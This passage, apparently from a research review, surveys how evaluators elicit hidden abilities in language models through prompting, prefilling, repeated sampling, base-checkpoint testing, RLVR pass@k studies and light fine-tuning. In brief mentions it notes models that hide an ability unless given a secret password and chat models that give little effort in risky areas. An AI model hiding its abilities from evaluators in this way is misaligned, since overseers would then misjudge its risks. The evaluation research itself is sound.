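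Examples can also lower performance. In the LessWrong experiments, gpt-3.5-turbo did much worse at chess when the system message gave three sample outputs, "Bb3", "O-O" and "aRxd3#". The samples came without positions, so they showed the model only what a move looks like. The last one is also incorrect notation (it should be "Raxd3#"), which may have made things worse.

The chess results may not carry over to other developers' models. In a forum post, *Rauno's Shortform*, Rauno reports that Dynomight found no comparably large gap between base and chat models in other families. Chess also remains difficult for later models. A blog post by jonathan (2026), *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, reproduces a summary, written by Claude, of results from ChessBench, a chess benchmark for language models. The summary puts the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, at 1149 Elo, though the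 scale may not match Acher's. It identifies failure to keep track of the board as the main problem.

In the same summary, Claude Opus chose a legal move 73% of the time when the prompt listed every legal move, up from 8% without the list. The list supplies the legal moves that the model was failing to find for itself, so the improvement doesn't count as recovering a hidden ability.

### Writing the first words of the answer

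Some models and interfaces let an evaluator prefill the answer, which means writing its first words and having the model continue from there. This helps if post-training has made a good answer unlikely mainly by making its opening unlikely. The probability of an answer is

**P(answer) = P(opening) × P(rest of the answer | opening)**.

In the earlier example, post-training reduced the probability of a blunt answer to about 0.17%. Suppose the blunt answer always starts with "No", the model starts with "No" 0.2% of the time, and it then completes the blunt answer 84% of the time. Multiplying these probabilities gives about 0.17%. An evaluator who writes the "No" for the model raises the probability of the blunt answer to 84% without changing the weights.

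When prefilling recovers an ability, it shows that the model can finish an answer it rarely begins. The evidence is weaker when the opening supplies part of the answer. The first line of a proof may contain the proof's key idea, and "No" is a complete answer to a yes-or-no question. A useful control is to give the same opening to a model known to lack the ability. Prefilling can also lower a score. If an answer begins "The correct option is", the model has to choose an option before it can work through the problem.

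### Telling the model what to do

An evaluator can explicitly instruct the model to produce the behaviour they want. If the behaviour then appears, the model could produce it but did not do so by default.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, ran such a test on emotional support. They used language models to grade conversations about grief, loneliness and similar problems. One measure, scored from 1 to 10, was advice restraint, which is whether a model holds back from giving advice when the user wants to be heard. GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1, an earlier OpenAI model (95% confidence interval 1.67 to 3.17), and offered unrequested advice about 1.9 times as often. The average over all nine measures fell by only 0.32, so an overall score would have hidden the change.

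The researchers then ran GPT-5 on 30 scenarios under two system prompts. One was their default prompt for a supportive conversation, and the other added an instruction to reflect and validate what the user said and not to advise unless asked. In their standard set-up, each scenario is a three-turn conversation in which another model plays the user, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 grades it twice. Because the two runs for each scenario grade the same conversation, they do not show how much GPT-5's behaviour would vary if the conversation were repeated. Two other models also graded the results.

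| Judge | Gain in advice restraint | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.46 | 2.71 to 4.19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.67 | 1.23 to 2.10 |
| GLM-5 | 1.50 | 0.94 to 2.11 |

All three judges scored GPT-5 clearly higher with the instruction, but for two of them the gain was less than half of Claude's estimate. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to Claude's unusually low scores for GPT-5's default conversations. By Claude's grading, the instruction brought GPT-5 to 9.32, above GPT-4.1's default level. The other judges' gains cannot confirm that the recovery was complete, because a gain of 1.5 points on one judge's scale cannot be compared with a fall of 2.44 on another's. GPT-4.1 gained only 0.75 from the instruction, and the confidence interval included zero.

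The instruction also nearly restates what the judges were measuring. Advice restraint means knowing when not to give advice, and the instruction to wait until the user asks supplies most of that judgment. The result shows that GPT-5 can hold back when told to, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-5 can tell for itself which users want advice.

Huang and colleagues call the change "training-induced suppression". They suspect that RLHF pushed the model too far toward being helpful, but they describe this as a hypothesis they are still testing. The instruction test cannot establish the cause without evidence from GPT-5 before post-training. GPT-4.1 is a different model, so comparing it with GPT-5 does not provide that evidence, and a model that had never been restrained by default might respond to the instruction just as well.

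### Asking many times

Repeated sampling leaves the prompt alone and looks for answers that the model gives only rarely. If an answer has probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in k independent samples is

**1 − (1 − p)^k**.

Under this formula, the chance of seeing the blunt answer is about 15% in 100 samples and 81% in 1,000, which matches the earlier figures. An evaluator who wants a 95% chance needs about 1,780 samples.

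Generating a correct answer is useful only if a person or program can recognise it. A program can test 1,000 attempts at a piece of code and keep one that works, but nobody can reliably do the same for 1,000 business plans. A majority vote doesn't help either, because it favours the most common answer and would discard a correct one that appears only twice in 1,000 samples.

An automatic checker has to be very accurate to find answers this rare. Among 1,000 samples, the evaluator should expect about 1.7 correct answers. If the checker also accepts 1% of the wrong answers, that adds about ten, so only about one accepted answer in seven is correct.

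Even with a perfect checker, the model may succeed by luck. If the answer to a mathematics problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, 1,000 random guesses will include it 63% of the time, so a success rate of 81% with that many attempts would be weak evidence of mathematical ability. Working code is better evidence, because random text almost never passes a good set of tests.

Evaluators can raise the sampling temperature to make rare answers more common, but this makes rare mistakes more common too. In Acher's games, the completion model's estimated Elo was 1742 when it always took the most probable token and 1519 at a temperature of 0.8. Sampling more randomly may help when a checker can pick out the good answers, but in a chess game every sampled move counts.

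### The cost of choosing the best prompt

All these methods invite an evaluator to try several prompts and report the best, and the luck in that result can be large. Suppose that ten prompts are equally good and that the model's true accuracy with each is 50%. On a test of 200 questions, chance alone gives each score a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200) = 3.5 percentage points.

The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the mean. The best prompt would therefore score about 55.4%, an apparent gain of more than five points, even though the prompts make no difference. With 50 prompts, the apparent gain would be about eight points.

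In practice the inflation is usually smaller, because every prompt is tested on the same questions and a model tends to fail the hard ones whatever the wording. If the correlation between any two prompts' scores is r, the expected inflation is multiplied by √(1 − r). At a correlation of 0.75, the five points become 2.7. If the model gets the same questions right with every prompt, there is no inflation.

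Scoring the chosen prompt on held-out questions removes the inflation, so in this example its score would average 50%. If the held-out set also has 200 questions, that score has a standard error of 3.5 points, so a real gain of two or three points would be hard to detect. With 2,000 questions, the standard error falls to 1.1 points.

### When no prompt works

If a prompt raises a model's score on held-out questions well above chance without giving away the answer, that proves the model has the ability, but the model may still have it even if researchers search and find no such prompt.

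If 1,000 samples from one prompt contain no correct answer, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the probability of a correct answer under that prompt is below about 0.3%. This does not rule out the blunt answer, which would be missing from about 19% of such runs. The limit also doesn't apply to other prompts. A model trained to show an ability only after a secret password could fail on every prompt that lacks the password.

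If a long search fails to find an ability, the model is more likely to lack it, especially if the search covers the formats in which the task would have appeared in the pretraining data. How much more likely depends on whether the search would have found the ability if it were there, which is hard to know in advance. An evaluator who tested GPT-4o only with ordinary chat prompts would have concluded that it could barely play chess. Willison describes the work that led to the better prompt as extensive, and Dynomight already had a reason to keep looking, because an older OpenAI model played well.

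## Is the base checkpoint a better guide to what a model can do?

Because post-training can hide an ability, some AI safety researchers have proposed that developers test the base checkpoint, the model as it was before post-training, for dangerous capabilities as well as the chat model. One of them compares the problem to training a chess program by rewarding it for close games and punishing it whenever it wins. The program's rating would fall because it would always lose, but it would still have a great deal of chess ability, since it takes skill to lose narrowly to opponents of every standard. Testing the version from before this training would give a higher rating.

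Supporters of the idea also mention abilities that nobody would think to look for in a chat model. A few users of the GPT-4 base model reported that it could name the author of a draft after reading a few paragraphs. Chat models often decline to guess. The reports are anecdotal, but pretraining encourages the skill, because knowing who wrote a text helps predict how it continues.

Critics reply that developers train chat models for most of the abilities that worry evaluators, such as writing software, solving mathematical problems and carrying out long tasks. Base models tend to do badly on long, open-ended tasks, and the critics expect this to remain true even after a lot of work on the prompt. They agree that a chat model may refuse or make little effort in areas such as biological weapons and cybercrime. For those areas they recommend testing a helpful-only model, which keeps the benefits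 of post-training.

A helpful-only model avoids refusals, but it goes through much of the same post-training as the chat model. It would probably share any other weaknesses that this training causes, such as the loss of variety that Sorensen and colleagues measured. The base checkpoint avoids these weaknesses if an evaluator can get it to attempt the task.

### Agent tasks with the GPT-4 base model

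The critics' best-known evidence comes from METR (2024), which ran the GPT-4 base model as an agent. A simple program executed each command the model wrote and returned the result, which the model used to write the next one. The 195 tasks included building a small web server, repairing a faulty one and solving programming puzzles. The base model's prompt included a demonstration of how an agent behaves.

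The base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks (plus or minus 2 points), and the chat version that OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30% (plus or minus 6) with the same simple program. METR found a gain of similar size from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. It then tried to improve the chat model's results with better prompts, more tools and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. These changes raised the score only to 38%, which was not a statistically significant increase.

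The comparison has some known biases. METR spent only a day or two on the base model's prompt and thought more work would probably improve the results. It also kept some groups of tasks only after seeing a GPT-4 Turbo agent succeed on at least one task in the group, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents of about that strength. Question answering and reasoning made up about 60% of the total weight, so this was only partly a test of long tasks. Still, better prompting would have had to raise the base model's score sixfold to match the chat model's. Anyone who had tested only the base checkpoint would have badly underestimated the product OpenAI was about to release.

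These models date from 2023, and the result is best taken as describing models of that time. Developers now put instruction data and worked reasoning into the last stages of pretraining, as the Olmo 3 team did, so a current base model may be a better agent than GPT-4's base model was. But post-training for agent tasks has also become far more extensive, which would widen the gap between base and post-trained models.

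### Twenty attempts at school mathematics

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) reported nearly the opposite on problems short enough to solve in a single answer. It compared eight base models, from 0.6 billion to about a trillion parameters, with their chat versions and scored them by pass@20. One benchmark was GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school math word problems. The prompt asked for step-by-step working and included either eight worked examples or none.

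| Model | Base, no examples | Chat, no examples | Base, eight examples | Chat, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 86.5% | 84.8% | 83.3% | 85.8% |
| SmolLM 3B | 86.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 90.1% |
| Llama 3 3B | 56.7% | 61.9% | 73.9% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.7% | 67.9% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.7% | 67.0% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8% | 58.2% | 95.4% | 91.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6% | 69.9% | 97.1% | 95.8% |
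| Kimi K2 | 98.9% | 67.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% |

Without examples in the prompt, seven of the eight chat models did worse than their base models, and the chat version of Llama 3 70B was behind by 32.67 points. With eight examples, base models led by at most about four points and chat models by at most about seven. Munjal and colleagues conclude that the chat models depend on particular prompting patterns.

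The low scores in the third column seem to be poor measures of mathematical ability. The smallest chat model beat the largest by 17 points, and four models with 8 billion to about a trillion parameters all scored between 67% and 70%. Something in the test seems to have made the larger models miss a similar share of the questions regardless of their skill.

The answer format is one possible explanation. The chat models had to put their working and answer into JSON, a structured data format, and software repaired malformed output. The base models could write freely, and a small language model then extracted the final answer. Eight examples may have helped the chat models partly by showing them how to lay out a response.

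The base and chat models also produced their answers by different methods. For the base models, Munjal and colleagues used chain-of-thought decoding, which takes the 20 most probable first tokens and continues from each one with the most probable text, giving 20 answers with different openings. They sampled the chat models' answers at a temperature of 0.05, which multiplies every difference in log-probability by 20. If one token is 1.5 times as likely as another, the model at this temperature picks it more than 3,000 times as often. Most of a chat model's 20 answers to a question were therefore probably nearly identical.

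This strongly affects pass@20. If a model solves a problem in 30% of varied attempts, 20 such attempts have a 99.9% chance of including a correct answer. That chance is zero if all 20 are copies of one wrong answer. The base models' scores are therefore close to a true pass@20, while the chat models' scores are closer to pass@1. Munjal and colleagues acknowledge the difference and leave a comparison using the same sampling for both to future work.

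A second mathematics benchmark shows how much scores can depend on the grading software. On Math-500, a set of 500 harder problems, the Qwen3 14B chat model scored 10.8 points below its base model under a standard grader but only 0.8 points below under another, Math-Verify. For Qwen3 8B, switching to Math-Verify eliminated a 12.4-point gap. Most of the other chat models scored higher than their base models under both graders. These results are hard to reconcile with a general loss of mathematical ability.

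Munjal and colleagues also used MedCalc, a test of clinical calculations such as risk scores and drug doses. Without examples in the prompt, the base models did better in six of the eight pairs. The two largest gaps, 33 points for Llama 3 3B and 23 for SmolLM 3B, are doubtful. The two base models come from different developers, but their published scores match to two decimal places in six of the seven question categories, which suggests a copying error.

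Sampling may explain some of the rest. The base models won in every pair on questions about risk and diagnosis, but the chat models won in three of the eight pairs on laboratory calculations. Clinical risk scores are often small whole numbers, so 20 varied guesses have a good chance of including the right one. However, the MedCalc gap did not close when the prompt included a worked example. Llama 3 70B's chat model went from 7 points behind to 19 behind. This part of the study most needs repeating with equal sampling.

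The GSM8K results show that changing only the prompt can raise a chat model's score by around 30 points. The evaluator did not need the base checkpoint to recover those points, but the base checkpoint's score was still useful as a warning. If a chat model scores 30 points below its own base model on school mathematics, the test was probably unsuitable for it.

### What a base model's few-shot score predicts

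In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) compared base models with instruction-tuned versions of the same models. They did the tuning themselves, which gave them closer control than a study of released chat models allows. They took base models with 7 or 13 billion parameters from the LLaMA-2 and Mistral families and produced 90 tuned models, using instruction versions of 37 existing language datasets as training data. In the comparison, the tuned models received only an instruction, while the base models received worked examples.

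Without examples, the base models scored close to random guessing. With examples, their scores across tasks were significantly correlated with those of the tuned models, so the tasks a base model could do from examples tended to be ones the tuned model could do from an instruction. The mix of tasks in the tuning data also mattered. The researchers also trained models to write their own examples of a task before answering, and gave those examples to the base model. The results fitted the same pattern.

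Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that pretraining limits what both base and chat models can do. Their evidence supports the more modest claim that a base model's few-shot scores help to predict which tasks its chat version can do. A correlation between the two sets of scores doesn't show whether one set is lower. If a chat model scored exactly 20 points below its base model on every task, the correlation would be perfect, but the chat scores would still understate what the model can do. The study also used only SFT, without the preference optimisation and reinforcement learning that commercial chat models receive.

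The base checkpoint may have little to reveal in some areas, possibly including population statistics, even though post-training makes chat models worse at matching known distributions of answers. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) tests models' knowledge of such statistics against ten large American datasets on health, work, education, crime and other subjects. A typical question is whether a person of 16 has ever used marijuana. For models with public weights, the paper reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly and compares them with the survey. For closed models, it repeats the question many times and counts the answers.

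Plečko and colleagues found that language models did poorly overall. Reading the probabilities directly removes one common reason for a low score, because the result doesn't depend on whether the model writes a figure. A model may still score poorly because it hasn't learned the statistics, in which case the base checkpoint would fail too.

### Many attempts before and after reasoning training

The strongest evidence that base models can do things their post-trained versions cannot comes from tests that allow hundreds of attempts at each math problem. Developers train reasoning models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether this training lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems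 it could already solve.

For mathematics, they compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other groups had trained by RLVR from the base checkpoint, without SFT in between. Both versions received the same prompt, without examples, and were sampled at the same temperature. This avoids the main weakness of Munjal and colleagues' comparison.

With one attempt, the RLVR-trained models were well ahead. As the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and passed them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version with 128 attempts at each. As Yue and colleagues' own training progressed, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell.

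The pass@k curves of a base model and its trained version can cross. Suppose the base model solves each of 100 problems in 5% of its attempts, and training raises this to 50% on 80 of the problems but reduces it to zero on the other 20. The trained model then has a pass@1 of 40%, compared with 5% for the base model. But the trained model can't exceed 80%, however many attempts it gets. The base model overtakes it at 32 attempts per problem and reaches 99.4% at 100.

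The idealised formula for reward training does not allow this. It multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every problem, so the trained model should be ahead at every k. Real training works from a limited number of samples. In GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, the model writes a group of answers to a problem, and each answer's learning signal, called its advantage, is

**advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ (group standard deviation + ε)**,

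where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If every answer in the group is wrong, every reward equals the average and all the advantages are zero. A problem that the model solves in 1% of attempts will produce a group of eight wrong answers 92% of the time, and the model then learns nothing from it. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems change the same weights and may make the rare solution rarer still. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes a related failure, in which training commits to a wrong approach before any of the rare correct solutions have turned up. Its model predicts that the losses will be concentrated on problems at the edge of the base model's ability.

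Yue and colleagues tried two ways to bring the trained model's pass@k up to the base model's, and neither worked. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its answers were as unpredictable as the base model's improved its pass@k slightly, but not enough to catch up. Adding a weak KL penalty, which should keep the trained model closer to the base model, left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

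At large k, a model might reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the working on the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, a much harder mathematics competition with 30 problems, the counts were five of six for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and four of six for the trained model. The AIME counts are too small to support a firm conclusion.

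The pattern also appeared in programming, where tests are hard to pass by chance. But the starting models in the programming experiments were already post-trained, as was the starting model in a test with images. Those results show that further training can reduce the range of problems a model solves, but they are not evidence about base checkpoints.

#### Counting only sound reasoning

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) challenges the conclusion with a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a correct answer only if another language model also approves the working. The paper confirms that the base model catches up with the trained one by ordinary pass@k, but finds that the trained model stays clearly ahead by CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 and 2025, up to 1,024 attempts. The researchers also read many solutions and found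 that the base model often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement even by CoT-Pass@K.

The dispute then depends on how well a language model can judge the working. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tests this by planting errors in solutions. The judges mostly responded to whether the working agreed with the final answer. They were much less likely to approve a solution when its final answer was wrong, but approval rose again when the same wrong answer appeared consistently throughout the working. If the judges cannot reliably find errors in the steps, the stricter measure amounts to ordinary pass@k wherever most answers are correct. The average difference between the two measures was 19.7 points for one generation of models and 4.1 for the next.

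This audit weakens the reply but doesn't restore the original claim. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so some of a base model's successes in 1,024 attempts must be luck, and people have read the model's reasoning on only a few problems.

#### Whether training can add new abilities

Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one, did extend a model's range. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored clearly higher than its base model along the whole pass@k curve.

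Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combined a small amount of distillation with RLVR. They first gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem to find which ones it could barely solve and which it could not solve at all. They chose ten of each, trained the model on a teacher's solutions to these 20 problems, and then ran ordinary RLVR on harder problems. They went through this whole process three times. On average across five starting models and three mathematics benchmarks, this method raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5.

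Cai and colleagues present this as reinforcement learning that moves beyond the base model, but it also fits the original finding, since the improvement needed a teacher and RLVR alone produced none. At least three of the five "base" models had already been post-trained. Cai and colleagues also cite work in which longer, carefully controlled RLVR did extend what models could solve. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for longer would eventually overtake its base model, and the results from their relatively small models may not apply to the much larger systems companies release today.

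The base checkpoint is most useful when the ability is rare and success is easy to check. For working exploit code, pass@1000 may be the relevant measure of risk. A single attempt would make the base checkpoint look far weaker than it is. For each of six training algorithms, Yue and colleagues found that the base model's pass@256 was more than 40 points above the trained model's pass@1. However, the released model may have lost an ability that the base checkpoint shows.

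### Giving every model the same training first

A chat model has usually seen thousands of questions followed by neatly formatted answers, while a base model may have seen few, so comparing them directly mixes the effect of this practice with any difference in ability. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed train-before-test, which uses supervised fine-tuning to give every model the same practice. They found that this made model rankings more consistent across benchmarks and removed apparent gaps between older and newer models, according to Wang and Heckel (2026) in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*.

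But the choice of training examples can determine the result. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, and its accuracy on MATH500 differed by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Some benchmarks, including AIME, have no official training set, and others have a poor one. MMLU tests general knowledge, but its training set consists largely of reading comprehension.

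#### One labelled example, then a vote

Wang and Heckel's alternative needs only one question with a known answer. It has two stages, both of which use GRPO:

1. The model answers the labelled question 32 times, and each correct answer earns a reward. It repeats this 100 times. One question cannot teach much mathematics, but it can teach the model what a complete answer looks like and where to put the result.
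2. The model works through the benchmark's own questions without seeing the correct answers. It answers each question 32 times, and the most common answer is treated as correct. Every response that agrees with it earns a reward. This stage takes 300 steps of four questions each, or 38,400 responses.

The evaluator then scores the model in the normal way, averaging over 32 answers to each question.

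The second stage works when the correct answer is the model's most common one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and six wrong answers 10% of the time each. The right answer will win almost every vote, and training will push its probability toward 100%. If the model instead gives one wrong answer 45% of the time and the right one 30%, the wrong answer will usually win the vote and training will reinforce it. The final score should therefore be close to the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct.

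Because the method trains on the test questions, it might inflate the scores. To check this, Wang and Heckel split MATH500 into two sets of 250 questions, trained a range of models on one set and tested them on both. Accuracy was only slightly lower on the unseen set. The choice of labelled example made a difference of less than one point. The correlation between model rankings on two other mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, rose from 0.58 to 0.91 after the training, as one would hope if both tests measure mathematical skill.

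#### How the gap closed

Wang and Heckel applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, and to versions of it that other groups had fine-tuned for reasoning. The fine-tuned versions' published scores were higher by an average of 27.07 points. After every model received the same two-stage training, the gap almost vanished, and the base model outperformed several of the fine-tuned versions. The pattern held across two model sizes and four mathematics benchmarks.

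Unlike the other models, the one distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept its lead. This agrees with what Yue and colleagues found using a different approach. The exception also makes the method more credible, because an evaluator would learn nothing from a procedure that brought every model to the same score.

The largest change was in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Its base version scored 0.6% on MATH500 in the published results and 40.5% after the training, while its fine-tuned version fell from 50.0% to 46.3%. The gap between them shrank from 49.4 points to 5.8. An evaluator who relied on the 0.6% score would have concluded that the base model could do almost no mathematics. Without this training, a base model's score can understate its ability far more than a chat model's score does, which undermines its use as a safeguard.

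Part of the shrinkage probably comes from differences in test conditions. The scores before training are from the original papers, which used differing prompts and settings, while Wang and Heckel tested all the models under the same settings after training. A fair estimate of how much the training itself contributed would also need every model to be tested under those settings before training.

Wang and Heckel interpret the vanished gap as a sign that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. But their method is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, much like the training the fine-tuned versions had already received. The base model may also have caught up because it received similar training, in which case the earlier gains could have been real improvements that are easy to obtain.

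Both readings imply that the base model was close to having the ability. The researchers didn't show it how to solve the problems. They supplied the correct answer to only one easy question, and all the other rewards came from the model's own votes.

#### A clinical benchmark

Clinical diagnosis is less familiar to most models than mathematics, and hospitals might act on a model's score. Wang and Heckel used MIMIC-CDM, a benchmark in which a model diagnoses patients from their history, examination findings, laboratory results and imaging reports. It has no training set, and building one would require doctors to label cases.

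Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters scored 21.9% before training, which is worse than guessing, and 42.3% afterward. Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters reached about the level of the human doctors in an earlier study. MedGemma 4B, a medical model, rose from 69.4% to 86%. The MedGemma version tested was already instruction-tuned, so ordinary post-training had not given it enough practice with this task. Unfamiliar tests can therefore understate the abilities of chat models as well as base models.

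The first stage was essential here. When Wang and Heckel skipped it for a small Qwen model, the votes converged on a single diagnosis, and the model answered "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses. It received the full reward because the votes were unanimous, but its accuracy was only 25%. An evaluator who saw only that final accuracy might have concluded that the model knew no medicine.

The method is practical for short questions. On GSM8K with a small model, it took 6.6 times as long as a direct test, compared with 32 times for supervised train-before-test. It is poorly suited to writing code, because correct programs can differ and agreement is a bad guide to whether they work. Wang and Heckel have not yet extended it to tasks in which a model acts over many steps, where the GPT-4 base model did badly. To find out what a base model could do on those tasks, an evaluator needs another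 way to train it, such as using human demonstrations or an automatic check of the result.

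## What does light fine-tuning recover, and when does it teach something new?

When a chat model's score rises after light fine-tuning, the model may have recovered an old ability or learned a new one. The score before fine-tuning understated what the model could do only if the training recovered something, and the scores alone cannot show whether it did. A single run can also both recover old abilities and teach new ones. Dierking and colleagues' recognition training restored steerability on the cultural questions but raised recognition of political positions well above where it had started.

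The ideal control would be a comparable model that never had the ability, but no such control is available for a commercial chat model because nobody knows everything it learned in pretraining. Researchers have instead studied small models with a known training history, or found ways to limit or measure what fine-tuning could have taught.

### Abilities that return within a few steps

Jain and colleagues studied small models. One was the letter-counting network described earlier, whose ability they wrote directly into its weights. They also trained small language models from scratch on strings generated by a formal grammar, which is a set of rules for building strings. Two markers before each string specified the kind of task, such as counting, and the letter to use. Because the researchers generated all the data, they knew what each model had learned and how often it had been trained on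 each task.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models until an old ability seemed to be gone. When they trained the models again on a sample of the original data, the ability came back after a few weight updates. Control models that had never had the ability took longer to learn it. The researchers could also get a model to use the ability again by deleting a few weights or neurons. Deleting weights is very unlikely to teach a network to count, so the ability must still have been there.

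Language models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, showed the same quick recovery. Jain and colleagues warn that a developer who fine-tunes a model for an unrelated purpose could accidentally remove its safety training.

Jain and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can hide an ability without erasing it. They used a learning rate well below that of pretraining, which favours small changes to the network. Commercial post-training is longer and covers many more tasks, so we cannot infer from their results how often this happens in chat models.

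### Training a handful of parameters

An evaluator can limit how much fine-tuning teaches a model by limiting how many parameters the training can change. A parameter in the common 32-bit format holds at most 32 bits, so 100 parameters hold at most 3,200 bits, or about 400 letters of plain text. If a model translates French well after fine-tuning has changed only 100 parameters, nearly all the vocabulary must already have been in the model.

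Elizabeth Donoway and nine co-authors applied this idea in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025). They measured the gap between a pretrained model's performance and its performance after full fine-tuning, then tested how much of that gap they could close by training only a small number of randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the gap. Closing 95% of it took thousands to tens of thousands, still a tiny fraction of the parameters in a model with billions.

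The share of the gap recovered followed a logistic (S-shaped) curve as the number of parameters increased. This pattern held across task formats, subjects, model families and sizes, and for reasoning models. "Up to half" describes the best cases, so some tasks recovered less. The experiments started from pretrained models, so they show how little training is needed to bring out an ability that a base model doesn't display, but they don't test whether post-training had hidden it.

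*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) offers similar evidence for a chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 76% on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K before training. The table shows its scores after reinforcement learning with GRPO and after SFT.

| Parameters trained | Reinforcement learning | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen parameters hold at most 416 bits, far too few to teach a model arithmetic. The chat model must already have been close to solving the additional problems, so its 76% score understated what it could do. But this doesn't prove that post-training hid the ability. Munjal and colleagues found that changing only the prompt could move a chat model's GSM8K score by around 30 points, so some of the gain may have come from fitting the model's answers to the test.

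An evaluator who had trained only 13 parameters with SFT alone would have found less than half of the available improvement. SFT may use some of that small capacity to copy the style of someone else's solutions, whereas reinforcement learning lets the model keep its own wording. The paper notes that supervised training on the model's own outputs might behave differently.

Limiting the number of examples has a similar purpose. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports fine-tuning chat models on 29 solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct recovered substantial reasoning performance, while the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse. The smaller models still got better at predicting the text of held-out solutions, so they seem to have learned what such reasoning looks like without reasoning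 better.

Every model trained on the same 29 solutions, so the examples alone cannot explain the largest model's gain. The largest model may already have had more of the ability, but larger models also tend to learn more from the same data. Comparing models of different sizes cannot separate these two explanations.

### Training on the model's own answers

Another way to keep new knowledge out of the training is to use labels that the model produced itself. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, a January 2026 post on LessWrong, reports experiments in which the model labels a set of examples, a procedure makes the labels logically consistent, and the model trains on them. For instance, two different answers to the same math problem cannot both be labeled correct.

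The best version of the method, which repeats the process several times, recovered 91% to 99% of the improvement from training on correct labels. In the post, one round of training on the model's own consistent labels worked almost as well as training on correct labels for GSM8K and Alpaca (a set of general instructions), but not for TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. A model that shares a misconception can give the same wrong answer every time, just as Wang and Heckel's small Qwen model produced unanimous votes for appendicitis.

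These results came from training sets of about 2,000 examples. With about 30,000, correct labels did better than the models' own labels, and the post suggests that the larger runs taught the models something new. Evaluators can use this comparison to estimate how much of a gain comes from the correct answers. If correct labels improve a score by 20 points and the model's own labels improve it by 18, the correct answers added only about two points. The other 18 came from knowledge the model already had, practice with the format, or the consistency rules.

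### Measuring how much a model absorbs

Counting parameters gives an upper limit on what training could have taught, but the amount actually learned may be much smaller. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure that amount in bits. Losses here are in bits, so the logarithm is to base 2. For n training examples, excess description length (EDL) is

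**EDL = sum of the losses on the n examples − n × final test loss**,

where each loss in the sum comes from the model as it was just before it trained on that example.

The name comes from sending messages. Suppose Alice has the questions and their labels, Bob has only the questions, and both have identical copies of the model. Alice sends each label in a code based on the model's predictions, so the less probable the label is under the model, the longer the message. After each label, both train their copies on it in the same way. The first term of the formula is the total length of her messages, and the second is the length she would need to send n new labels using the final model. The difference is the information the model absorbed in training that helps it with new questions.

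In a hypothetical case, a model starts out guessing on yes-or-no questions, so its loss is 1 bit per label. After training on 100 examples, its loss falls to 0.1 bit per label, which corresponds to giving the correct label a probability of about 93%.

Suppose the whole improvement comes right after the third example. Encoding the first three labels takes 3 bits and encoding the other 97 takes 9.7, for a total of 12.7. Encoding 100 new labels with the final model would take 10 bits, so the EDL is 2.7 bits. If the loss instead falls steadily over all 100 examples, the labels take about 0.55 bits each on average, or 55 in total. The EDL is then about 45 bits, although the final loss is the same.

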